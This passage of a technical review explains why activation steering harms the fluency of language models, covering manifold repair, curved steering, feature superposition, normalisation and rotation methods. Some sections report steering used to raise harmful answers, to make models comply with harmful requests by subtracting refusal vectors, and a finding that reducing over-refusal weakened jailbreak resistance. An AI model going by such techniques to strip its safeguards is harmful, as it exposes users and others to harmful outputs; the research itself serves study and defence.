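The repair might improve fluency only by undoing part of the steering, since weaker edits are usually more fluent. The strengths Luo and colleagues used give some reason to suspect this. To reach the same fluency score, they needed a strength of 2 without the repair and 3 with it for the evil persona. For positive sentiment, they used 1.2 times the length of a typical activation without the repair and 1.6 times with it. They also acknowledge that the repair can lose information, and suggest that giving the diffusion model the activation without the added noise could reduce the loss.

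But the repaired edits achieved combinations of concept and fluency that plain steering didn't reach at any strength tested, so weakening doesn't fully explain their effect. If it did, a repaired edit would behave like an ordinary edit at a lower α and land on the same concept–fluency curve.

Luo and colleagues also trained diffusion models of different sizes, and for different lengths of time, on activations from a smaller Llama. The better-trained ones gave higher concept and fluency scores. If their only advantage had been removing more of the steering, the concept score should have fallen.

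The repair might still help by removing most of the edit at tokens where it does the most harm, such as where the grammar needs a full stop, and leaving it alone where the concept fits. This could beat any constant α even if being outside the normal range causes little of the harm. The repair can also bring an activation's length back to normal, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and direction. A useful control would be to restore only the length, or to shrink each edit by as much as the diffusion model does, and compare the fluency.

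*A Coin Flip Per Token* also doesn't rule out that its safeguards work by weakening the edit. It reports better text with the safeguards on than off under the same steering, and concludes that they work by keeping activations on the manifold instead. The same vector is added in both cases, but a later correction could still remove part of it.

Another approach changes the later layers instead of the activation. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model whose layers keep only the strongest of a set of features, so they can remove unusual components that steering introduces. In a test modelled on that of Luo and colleagues, this model's fluency fell much more slowly than an ordinary model's as steering strength increased, and its best concept score was higher, at about 0.23 against 0.18. This fits the hypothesis, and the higher concept score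 is evidence against the possibility that the layers merely weaken the steering. However, the two models differ in architecture, so the comparison isolates the cause less well than switching a repair on and off in the same model would. The paper says only that off-manifold activations are "possibly" the reason for fluency loss.

### Steering along a curve

If real activations lie on a curved surface, adding a fixed vector will tend to move them off it, just as a straight line leaves the surface of a globe. Only a short step stays close to the surface, which would explain why fluency often holds up at low edit strengths and then falls quickly. Edits that follow the curve might therefore do less harm.

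In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 activations for each correct answer, which gave one point per day. The seven points formed a loop in the order of the week, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

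They then moved the activation from one day's point to another's, either in a straight line or along the curve, stopping at 50 places on each path to record the model's next-token probabilities. The straight path is

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

where h₀ and h₁ are the two end points and t goes from 0 to 1. Suppose the days were evenly spaced around a perfect circle. The midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would then be only about 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, far from the point for any day.

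Along the curve, the model's answer moved smoothly through the days in between. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any individual day. To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities were from those the unedited model gives, and added this up along each path. They did the same for months, letters and ages:

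| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Lower numbers mean more natural outputs, and the curve reduced the total by a factor of 2.8 on average.

The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path of natural output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, the curve had an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

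Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, measured a side effect of straight-line steering. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers then steered activations for lists with a mean of 300 towards those for lists with a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Halfway there, the model should have predicted numbers around 500 with the same spread. With a straight-line edit, the predictions reached 500 but were spread much too widely. Steering along a fitted curve largely preserved the spread.

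Both experiments are causal, because the researchers changed the path and observed the effect on the output, but neither tests the fluency of longer text. Wurgaft and colleagues looked only at the next token, and unnatural probabilities don't always produce bad text. If the model gives high probability to Tuesday and Friday but little to the days between them, either answer would still read well. The unrelated tokens are closer to the kind of damage that would make a paragraph less fluent.

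Ordinary steering also differs from these experiments in that a steering vector usually pushes an activation toward a concept without stopping between two known points, and can push it well past anything the model normally produces. Following a curve requires knowing its shape, which is easy for the days of the week but much harder for honesty or sycophancy. Wurgaft and colleagues leave abstract concepts and longer outputs to future work.

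*Curveball Steering* (2026) isolates the effect of curvature by using artificial surfaces with adjustable curvature. Straight-line steering failed badly once the curvature setting passed about 8, while the paper's curved method remained stable, and the difference grew with steering strength. This confirms that curvature can make straight-line steering fail, but artificial surfaces can't show how curved a real language model's activations are or how much that curvature affects its prose.

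### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the hypothesis into a formula. They assume that the later layers handle an activation well when it is near the manifold and less well as it moves away. They call this property validity, and model its average at steering strength α as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, L sets how far it can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply validity drops. All three have separate values for positive and negative strengths.

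The model then predicts two quantities. Preference is how strongly the language model favours an answer with the concept over one without it. Utility is meant to capture whether the answer is coherent and suits the task. Xu and colleagues express both as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

preference = (aα + c) D(α) + b

utility = k D(α) + d

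a, b, c, d and k are constants fitted to the data. Steering raises preference directly through aα, but affects utility only by reducing validity.

For example, let α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 1 and b = c = 0. At strengths of 1, 2 and 4, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. The concept gets stronger and then weaker, while utility falls throughout. Bas and Novak's steered outputs followed much the same pattern.

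Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to results from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and ten concepts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Most fits had an R² above 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83. The curves also fitted when the researchers changed the model's weights by increasing amounts instead of adding a vector to its activations.

The close fits are weaker evidence than they look. The formula has three adjustable constants for each direction of steering, plus others, so it can match many smooth curves that rise and fall. It also uses the strength of the edit rather than the distance from the manifold, which Xu and colleagues never measured. Any damage that grows smoothly with strength, such as interference between concepts, could produce a similar curve. The model is built on the assumption that steering reduces utility only by making activations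 less valid, so a good fit can't establish that.

For each question, they prepared two answers, one with the concept and one without, and defined utility from the total probability of the pair. This doesn't quite measure fluency either, because utility would fall if steering made the model prefer a third answer that was just as well written. The formula compactly describes how control and quality change together, but the cause it is supposed to explain is built into it as an assumption.

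The formula doesn't include a measure of how unusual each steered activation is. Luo and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model could provide one, because it should make larger errors on activations unlike those it was trained on. Researchers could then compare edits that are equally strong and add the concept equally often, and check whether those with more unusual activations produce worse text.

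## Why does pushing one concept disturb others?

Pushing one concept disturbs others because a model stores many concepts in the same few thousand numbers, and because a steering vector usually contains more than the intended concept. Researchers have measured the effects on behaviour in some detail. It is less certain that these disturbances make steered text repetitive or incoherent, since some edits change a wide range of a model's behaviour but barely affect its prose.

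### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer with 4,096 numbers could hold at most 4,096 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass more features through a narrow layer than the layer had numbers. The networks learned overlapping directions for the features, which is called superposition.

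The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sets out the mathematics. An activation is a sum of feature directions w, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

If the directions have length 1, a later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all other features j

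The sum on the right is called interference, or cross-talk. It is zero when the feature directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, every active feature adds a little to the readings of the others.

The smallest example in the survey stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can recover the first feature from h and the second from −h. This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the network detects neither. If each feature appears independently in 1% of cases, both appear together once in 10,000 cases. Dropping one feature to make room for the other would cause an error once in 100 cases, so sharing causes fewer errors when features are rare.

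Later work shows that the number of features active at once matters more than the number stored. For one linear map to read every combination of k active features accurately, the layer's width must grow roughly with k², but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

### The arithmetic of one steering vector

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their dot product averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016.

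Suppose a layer stores 100,000 features along random directions, and an ordinary token activates 50 of them at a strength of 1. The cross-talk reaching any other feature is a sum of 50 small numbers with random signs, so its typical size is √50/64, or 0.11. Suppose also that later layers zero out any reading below 0.5, as a ReLU with a negative bias does. On average, fewer than one of the inactive features will exceed 0.5 by chance.

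Adding αv, where v has length 1, shifts the reading of every other feature by α times its overlap with v, which is typically α/64. Combined with the ordinary cross-talk, this shift brings the typical disturbance to √(50 + α²)/64. Setting α to 8 therefore adds as much cross-talk as 64 extra active features.

| Steering strength α | α as a multiple of the activation's length | Typical cross-talk | Features switched on by accident |
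|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.17 | about 140 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 0.27 | about 3,400 |

The 50 active features and the cut-off of 0.5 are illustrative, so the exact counts mean little. Other values would give a similar pattern, in which weak edits barely affect unrelated features but the number of false signals rises very fast as the edits get stronger. Braun and colleagues' fluency scores fell similarly. The hypothesis about off-distribution activations also predicts such a curve. The two explanations overlap, because having thousands of false signals is one way for an activation to be unlike any that real text produces.

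Although each shift is small, the squared shifts over all 100,000 features add up to about 100,000 × α²/4,096, or 24α². Arranging the features better would barely reduce this total. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of d(d − m)/m for the sum of squared overlaps between d unit vectors in m dimensions. Here that comes to 23.4 per feature, almost the same as for random directions. However, the total doesn't measure damage, because most of the small shifts may have little effect on later layers.

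### What random directions leave out

A trained network doesn't place its features at random. Features that rarely appear together can point in opposite directions with little interference, as in the example with a single number, while related features often lie close to each other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives an example in which features for a hand game interfere with each other, as do features for a coin, but neither group interferes with the other. Pushing one concept may therefore disturb closely related ones far more than we would expect from an overlap of 1/64.

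Interference can also be useful. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network can arrange features that tend to appear together so that each one strengthens the reading of the others. An edit breaks this arrangement if it raises one feature without the others that normally appear with it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker can design an input to activate features in combinations that natural data never produces, and steering may do something similar by accident.

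Fine-tuning may crowd the features further. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering meant to suppress social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering worked as intended in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned ones it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions and so entangles unrelated behaviours.

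Overlap alone also can't explain which behaviours change most. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that side effects are highly asymmetric and that their size depends largely on the behaviour being disturbed, so some behaviours seem easy to change whatever the edit was for. If only overlap mattered, steering towards honesty would disturb politeness as much as steering towards politeness disturbs honesty, because a dot product is the same in either order.

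### Real associations and contaminated vectors

Two other kinds of side effect would occur even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction.

Some concepts often appear together in the text a model learned from, so pushing one can bring in others. A story steered towards carrots may also gain gardens and rabbits. Resampling has this side effect too, since stories that pass a filter for carrots will contain more rabbits than average. It doesn't harm fluency, and most readers wouldn't call it an error.

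Other side effects come from the examples used to build the vector. If activations are sums of features, the difference of means is

v = Σ (average fⱼ with the concept − average fⱼ without it) wⱼ

so every feature that is more common in one set of examples than in the other becomes part of the vector. Suppose that 60% of the carrot sentences are recipes, against 10% of the contrasting sentences. The vector then contains the carrot direction plus half of the recipe direction. At a strength of 8, the edit pushes "recipe" by 4, whereas chance overlap would push it by only about 0.125. Panickssery and colleagues' matched pairs help to avoid this.

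Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, investigated which of these problems matters most for whether steering works. Across six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets, they measured how quickly a model's preference for the intended answer rose with the steering strength. The best predictor of steerability, with a correlation of 0.76, was a signal-to-noise ratio: the squared length of the steering vector divided by the spread of the activations within each set of examples.

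A further test used artificial activations in superposition, where the true direction of the concept was known. How closely the estimated vector matched that direction had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, −0.33 with the number of active features, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. This suggests that a badly estimated vector is a bigger obstacle to steering than crowded features are. But the evidence is correlational, and the tests on real models used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether a cleaner vector gives more fluent text.

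### Measured side effects on behaviour

The broadest measurements come from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*. They used five steering methods on three instruction-tuned models to increase harmful answers, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. After each edit, they tested the model on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root-mean-square change on all the datasets the edit wasn't meant to affect.

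Social behaviours (such as sycophancy and trying to prolong the conversation) and normative judgment (moral and political views) changed most. The highest average entanglement was above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case.

Many of these changes don't look like real associations between concepts. Steering against answers that contradict the given text made Gemma more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning. If the two topics were linked in the world, both models should have moved the same way. The choice of method also mattered, since two methods for reducing made-up facts had opposite effects on how often Llama contradicted the given text.

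By default, Siu and colleagues rejected candidate edits that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They didn't measure fluency, so we can't tell from their results whether the edits with the worst side effects also produced the least fluent text.

Goyal and Daumé (2026) measured both in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They used five methods to steer four chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They chose the steering strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones.

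In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and method, perplexity fell or rose by less than 1, from starting values of about 4 to 7. General knowledge and arithmetic held up in these cases, which makes it less likely that repetitive text was keeping perplexity low. The models still refused most ordinary harmful requests, but their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass safeguards) fell in all 20 combinations. With a difference of means on Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score under jailbreaks fell from 0.55 to 0.27, while perplexity rose by only 0.04.

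This probably happens because a jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request more closely resemble those for a harmless one, so an edit that encourages compliance with harmless requests also encourages compliance with the jailbroken request. This side effect is serious, but the text can still be fluent.

The worst loss of fluency came from a vector trained directly to make the desired answers more likely. On Qwen 7B it raised perplexity from 3.78 to about 16 and cut the general-knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33. Yet it lowered jailbreak resistance by only 0.05, the smallest effect of all 20. Damage to fluency and damage to other behaviours can therefore occur separately, so testing for one is a poor way to detect the other.

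### The same behaviour from different vectors

If the contents of a vector affect fluency, vectors of equal length for the same behaviour should damage it by different amounts. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) report figures that can test this in *Genesis Steering*. They built refusal vectors from several safety datasets, usually with 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers from each, and scaled every vector to the same length. They added each vector at layer 16 of Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model, at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token.

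The table gives results for 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, at a strength of 8 on the researchers' scale. A response counts as degenerate if it repeats itself or ends in a loop, so a refusal can also be degenerate.

| Source of the vector | Refused | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 99% | 99% |
| WildJailbreak | 98% | 84% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73% | 36% |
| Multiple-choice pairs, read at the answer letter | 2% | 30% |
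| CoCoNot | 96% | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | 100% | 7% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 99% | 7% |
| Random direction | 1% | 5% |

The vectors from WildGuardMix and HH-RLHF had the same length and both made the model refuse almost everything, but one produced loops in 99% of responses and the other in 7%. The vector from multiple-choice pairs caused loops in 30% of responses with almost no effect on refusal. An edit's length and its success at the goal are therefore not enough to predict how much it will damage the text.

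Contamination is one possible explanation, but the WildGuardMix vector may also push harder towards refusal. At a strength of 4, it made the model refuse 56% of the instructions, against 37% for HH-RLHF, and neither vector caused loops. Once both refusal rates are close to 100%, they can't show which vector pushes harder. The gap in degenerate responses is also much smaller when the vectors are subtracted to make the model answer harmful requests. At a strength of −8 on one benchmark, 18% of responses were degenerate with WildGuardMix and 13% with HH-RLHF.

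WildGuardMix still had the best overall score of all the datasets, because Bodin and colleagues counted a success if any tested strength changed the model's answer without causing a loop, and this vector usually worked at lower strengths. Their software also always chose the most likely token, which encourages repetition.

Their tests on Llama 3.1 8B show a clearer case of contamination. They pooled the datasets and selected examples using scores meant to detect whether a model had seen a text in training. With one such score, the refusals and the helpful answers came from very different mixes of datasets. WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the 128 refusals but 74 of the 128 helpful answers, while CoCoNot supplied 41 refusals and only 5 helpful answers. The resulting vector therefore captured differences between the datasets as well as the difference between refusal and compliance.

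At a strength of −8, 56% of responses to harmful requests were degenerate with this vector, compared with about 15% for typical vectors from randomly selected examples. It was also much less effective, with 37% compliance against about 85%. Because the contaminated vector had the same length as the others, a stronger push towards the goal is unlikely to explain the extra damage. The selection had other faults, such as choosing refusals whose activations were unusually close to those of helpful answers, so the mismatch between datasets may not be the only cause.

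### Does interference cause the loss of fluency?

For a random direction, the squared shifts across 100,000 features sum to 24α² on average, however the features are arranged. If small accidental overlaps caused most of the damage, a random vector should harm the text about as much as a refusal vector of the same length. In these experiments, 5% of responses to ordinary instructions were degenerate with the random vector at a strength of 8, far fewer than with most of the refusal vectors. At −12 on harmful requests, the random vector reached 34%, while most of the refusal vectors were at or near 100%.

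Chance overlap may therefore matter for very strong edits, but it seems to be a minor cause at the strengths where refusal vectors begin to fail. The comparison is only suggestive because it uses one random direction. It also does not rule out that refusal vectors cause damage through larger overlaps with related features, which a random direction would mostly miss.

The content of the repetitive loops is also evidence against chance overlap. A language model's last step scores far more tokens than it has dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, so the directions that raise different tokens' scores must overlap. Adding the same vector at every step would therefore keep raising the scores of the same arbitrary tokens. This could well cause repetition, but the repeated words should be unrelated to the concept. The loops that Macocco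 and colleagues and Braun and colleagues describe are mostly about the concept, such as "carrots are carrot". A simpler explanation is that the edit pushes the concept itself too hard and for too long.

A direct test would vary how much a steering vector overlaps with other features, while keeping its length and its push on the concept fixed, and measure fluency. None of these studies ran such a test. Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled the overlap in their artificial activations, but those activations don't produce text. Bodin and colleagues judged text but didn't measure the overlaps. There is good evidence that interference changes other behaviours, but its role in the loss of fluency is still an inference.

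## What do the size of an edit and the model's normalisation do?

Large edits harm text partly because they weaken the influence of the context. Each layer rescales the activation to a fixed length before using it, so a longer steering vector leaves a smaller share for the content from the prompt and the sentence so far. Some researchers have tried to avoid this damage by rotating the activation towards the concept without lengthening it. Their results suggest that the angle of rotation matters much more than the activation's final length.

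### How normalisation shrinks the context

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply a step called RMSNorm before every attention and feedforward computation, as Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out. The step divides the activation by the root mean square of its numbers, then multiplies each number by a learned gain g:

RMSNorm(h) = g × h / √(average of the squared numbers in h)

The normalised activation always has the same length before the model applies the gain. Doubling every number in h therefore doesn't change the layer's input, which depends only on the direction of h. The residual stream keeps its length, because the model normalises only the copy that the layer reads.

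If an edit adds a vector that is perpendicular to h and k times as long, the sum is √(1 + k²) times as long as h, by Pythagoras. Normalisation shrinks the sum back to the fixed length, so the original content keeps only 1/√(1 + k²) of its scale.

If the edit comes just before the final normalisation, we can calculate the exact effect on the logits. They are weighted sums of the normalised numbers, so the context's contribution to them shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the context puts "the" 6 logits ahead of "banana", which makes "the" 403 times as likely.

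| Length of the added vector, relative to h | Scale of the original content | Odds of "the" over "banana", from the context alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 403 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 214 to 1 |
| 1 | 71% | 70 to 1 |
| 3 | 32% | 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 2 to 1 |

Adding a vector three times as long as h weakens the context's influence on token scores, like raising the temperature to about 3.2, which makes odd tokens far more likely. The steering vector also adds its own scores, which favour the same tokens regardless of the sentence.

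After an edit at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can still add useful content, but a long edit shrinks their share of the final vector too. Suppose h has length 10 and the later layers together add a perpendicular vector of length 10. Without an edit, their contribution is 71% as long as the final vector. If the edit adds a vector of length 30, perpendicular to both, the final vector's length is about 33 and their contribution falls to 30% of it.

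This also explains why the same α can be harmless at one layer and ruinous at another. Vu and Nguyen show that activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, so a vector that is short next to a late activation may be very long next to an early one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids the problem by scaling each edit to the activation it changes:

h → h + α‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and v has length 1. In the paper, α ranges from 0 to 1, so the strongest edit reduces the original content to 71% of its scale if v is perpendicular to h.

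Normalisation can weaken the edit itself, as well as the context. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), trained steering vectors worked less well at layers 23 and 24 of a Qwen mathematics model than at the neighbouring layers. Adding the layer 24 vector just after the next layer's normalisation, instead of before it, made it work as well as the layer 25 vector. Increasing α to make up for this kind of loss would shrink the context further.

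### When the prompt no longer matters

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved what happens if α keeps growing. They write the steered logits of a transformer as

logits = W · Norm(h + αv + R(α))

where W is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and R(α) is everything the later layers add. Each of those layers reads a normalised input, so its output can't exceed some limit, however large α is. The term αv has no limit and eventually dwarfs the other two. The logits then approach W · Norm(v), which doesn't contain h at all. Every prompt leads to the same probabilities for the next token.

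The likely tokens at this extreme are mostly words related to the concept. At α = 200, the ten most likely tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for mathematics included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

If the software also steers every new token, the probabilities are the same at each step, regardless of what the model has just written. If the software always picks the most likely token, the output is that one token repeated. This could explain why the loops in earlier experiments consisted of words about the concept, which chance overlap between features couldn't explain. But those edits must have been too small to reach the limit, because "carrots are carrot" still has a verb in the right place.

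### What happens at ordinary strengths

To study smaller values of α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a much simpler model with no attention, normalisation or stack of layers. Each context has its own freely adjustable vector, and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. They divide the vocabulary into separate concepts, and all the tokens in a context belong to one concept. Each token has one probability after contexts that share its concept and a lower one after all other contexts. The researchers assume that the trained model reproduces these probabilities exactly.

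They showed that adding a difference of means to the context's vector changes the probability of a token z to

p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(y) exp(αM(y)), summed over all tokens y

M(z) is the average log-probability of the token z after the contexts with the concept, minus its average after those without. It depends on the token but not on the sentence. Reweighting token probabilities by a factor exponential in M(z) is called an exponential tilt.

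For example, suppose the target concept is vegetables, the text so far is "The gardener picked up a", and M is 0 for "basket", 2 for "radish" and 3 for "carrot".

| α | basket | radish | carrot | Either vegetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

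The probability of "radish" rises and then falls as the edit gets stronger. The researchers proved that every token follows this pattern except those with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest M, which keep falling. Tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.

At α = 2 a vegetable is already very likely, and the model might output either one. Raising α to 5 makes a vegetable only slightly more likely, but that vegetable is now almost always a carrot. Past a certain strength, steering makes the concept only slightly more likely and mainly reduces variety. The peaks also occur at different strengths in different contexts, so a fixed α may be too weak for one sentence and too strong for another.

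### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven real models, which have the layers and normalisation that the simplified model lacks. The models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The researchers steered them towards 12 concepts, such as evil, lying and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it, and another 500 texts served as the contrast.

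The rise and fall in token probabilities appeared across models and concepts. It was least clear at early layers, where the tokens that came to dominate were often unrelated to the concept. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M will dominate. This was generally true only when the researchers steered at the final layer, where the real network most resembles the simplified model.

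They sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength to estimate the probability of a concept. They used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present, counting any related word, even in a text that made no sense. Most curves of probability against strength were roughly sigmoid, but early layers and harder concepts such as lying gave messier ones. In some cases punctuation became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the output broke down before the concept became dominant.

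When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the concept score rose, dipped and rose again as α increased. The first rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of this false peak. A high concept score at low α can therefore come from loosely related words.

### Does higher cross-entropy mean worse text?

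Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on ordinary text that the model didn't write. In the simplified model, a small α raises it by about

½ × α² × (variance of M)

where the variance is an average over contexts. In the gardener example the variance is 0.41. A strength of 0.1 raises cross-entropy by about 0.002 nats and a strength of 0.2 by about 0.009, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the cost.

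On a million tokens of web text, the real models showed the same pattern. Cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0 and rose on both sides. At large strengths it levelled off, as the prompt-independent limit predicts.

For a perfectly trained model, any change in the probabilities from π to q raises cross-entropy by KL(π‖q), even if the text is just as good. Best-of-n and rejection sampling also replace π with another distribution. For example, a sampler that returns only stories about carrots predicts ordinary stories badly, however well each carrot story reads. So the researchers' conclusion that steering "necessarily degrades global performance" does not have to mean that steering produces worse text.

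The α² also appears when we resample without editing. If we use resampling to tilt the base distribution by a reward instead of by M, the same formula gives the rise in cross-entropy, with the variance of the reward in place of the variance of M. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether editing harms fluency more than resampling does.

Their test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, is better evidence of damage, although it doesn't measure fluency. Accuracy fell as they steered the model further towards evil. A model could become more malicious without losing knowledge of academic subjects, so the lower score suggests that the edit interfered with more than the model's tone.

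A strong enough edit can remove the prompt's influence on the text. Resampling doesn't, because it draws every candidate from what the unmodified model would write for that prompt.

### Turning the activation without lengthening it

Since layers read only direction, it seems natural to describe an edit as a turn. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, turn the activation towards the steering vector and keep its length the same. If θ is the angle between the activation and the vector v, and both h and v stand here for directions of length 1, the new direction is

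[ sin((1 − t)θ) h + sin(tθ) v ] / sin θ

The number t sets what fraction of the angle to cover, from 0 (no change) to 1 (pointing exactly along v). The software then multiplies the result by the activation's original length.

You and colleagues' case for this method starts from what addition does to length. Adding a vector of length λ multiplies the length of the activation by

√(1 + (2λ‖h‖cos θ + λ²)/‖h‖²)

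The change therefore depends on the angle as well as on λ, so the same edit stretches some tokens' activations much more than others. If λ equals the length of the activation, the result is 1.41 times as long when v is perpendicular to the activation, 1.61 times as long when the cosine is 0.3, and 1.18 times as long when the cosine is −0.3.

However, keeping the length fixed doesn't protect the context. If h and v are perpendicular, turning h halfway towards v leaves the original content at 71% of its scale, the same as adding a vector of equal length and then normalising. Turning it 80% of the way leaves 31%, and turning it all the way leaves only the original length.

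You et al. tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One trained judge scored whether the answers were true, another scored whether they were informative, and the researchers multiplied the two scores.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.2 | 74.4 |
| Adding a difference of means | 49.7 | 68.0 |
| Turning, with length preserved | 54.6 | 77.8 |

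Rotating activations did better than adding a vector to them on both instruction-tuned models. The method also has a gate that rotates an activation only when it points towards the false answers, and rotates it further the more it points that way. Removing the gate made the score on Qwen, which had been stable, fall sharply at high strengths. Some of the advantage over addition may therefore come from editing fewer tokens rather than from preserving the activation's length.

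A test on the base version of Llama shows that edits can remove useful content from answers even when they preserve the activations' length. When the researchers raised the strength from 0.4 to 1, the share of true answers rose from 49% to 97%, but the share of informative ones fell from 97% to 12%. The combined score peaked at a strength of 0.5. This isn't direct evidence that the edits harm fluency, because an evasive answer can be perfectly fluent.

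*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also rotates activations and restores their original length. It limits the edit most tightly on tokens that have little to do with the concept, to avoid large rotations that bring no benefit.

### Is the original length the best one?

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied the angle and the length separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered the models for truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity at a layer three-quarters of the way through the network.

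They first checked where the models store these concepts by training simple classifiers on the activations. For sentiment in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier was right 92.5% of the time with the full activation, 92.4% with only its direction, and 53.4% with only its length, which is close to guessing. The other models and concepts gave similar results, so the models store these concepts almost entirely in the activation's direction.

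In the main experiment, the researchers set the cosine between each token's activation and the steering vector to a chosen value, γ, and multiplied the activation's original length by β. They measured how much perplexity rose when the steered model predicted passages from Wikipedia. This can't show how the model's own writing reads. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered value, averaged over models and datasets.

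| Cosine γ | 10% shorter | Original length | 10% longer | 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

For small turns, the original length was as good as any. At γ = 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs and cut average perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The added length had little effect on how well the steering worked.

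The effect of length is real, but it matters mainly for edits that already badly damage fluency. If a model's normal perplexity is 10, the best edit at γ = 0.7 raises it to 835. At the original length, turning the activations by γ = 0.3, where length hardly mattered, improved the target measure by 6.0 percentage points. Turning further added little and then reduced the gain, which was 6.7 points at γ = 0.5 and 3.5 at γ = 0.7.

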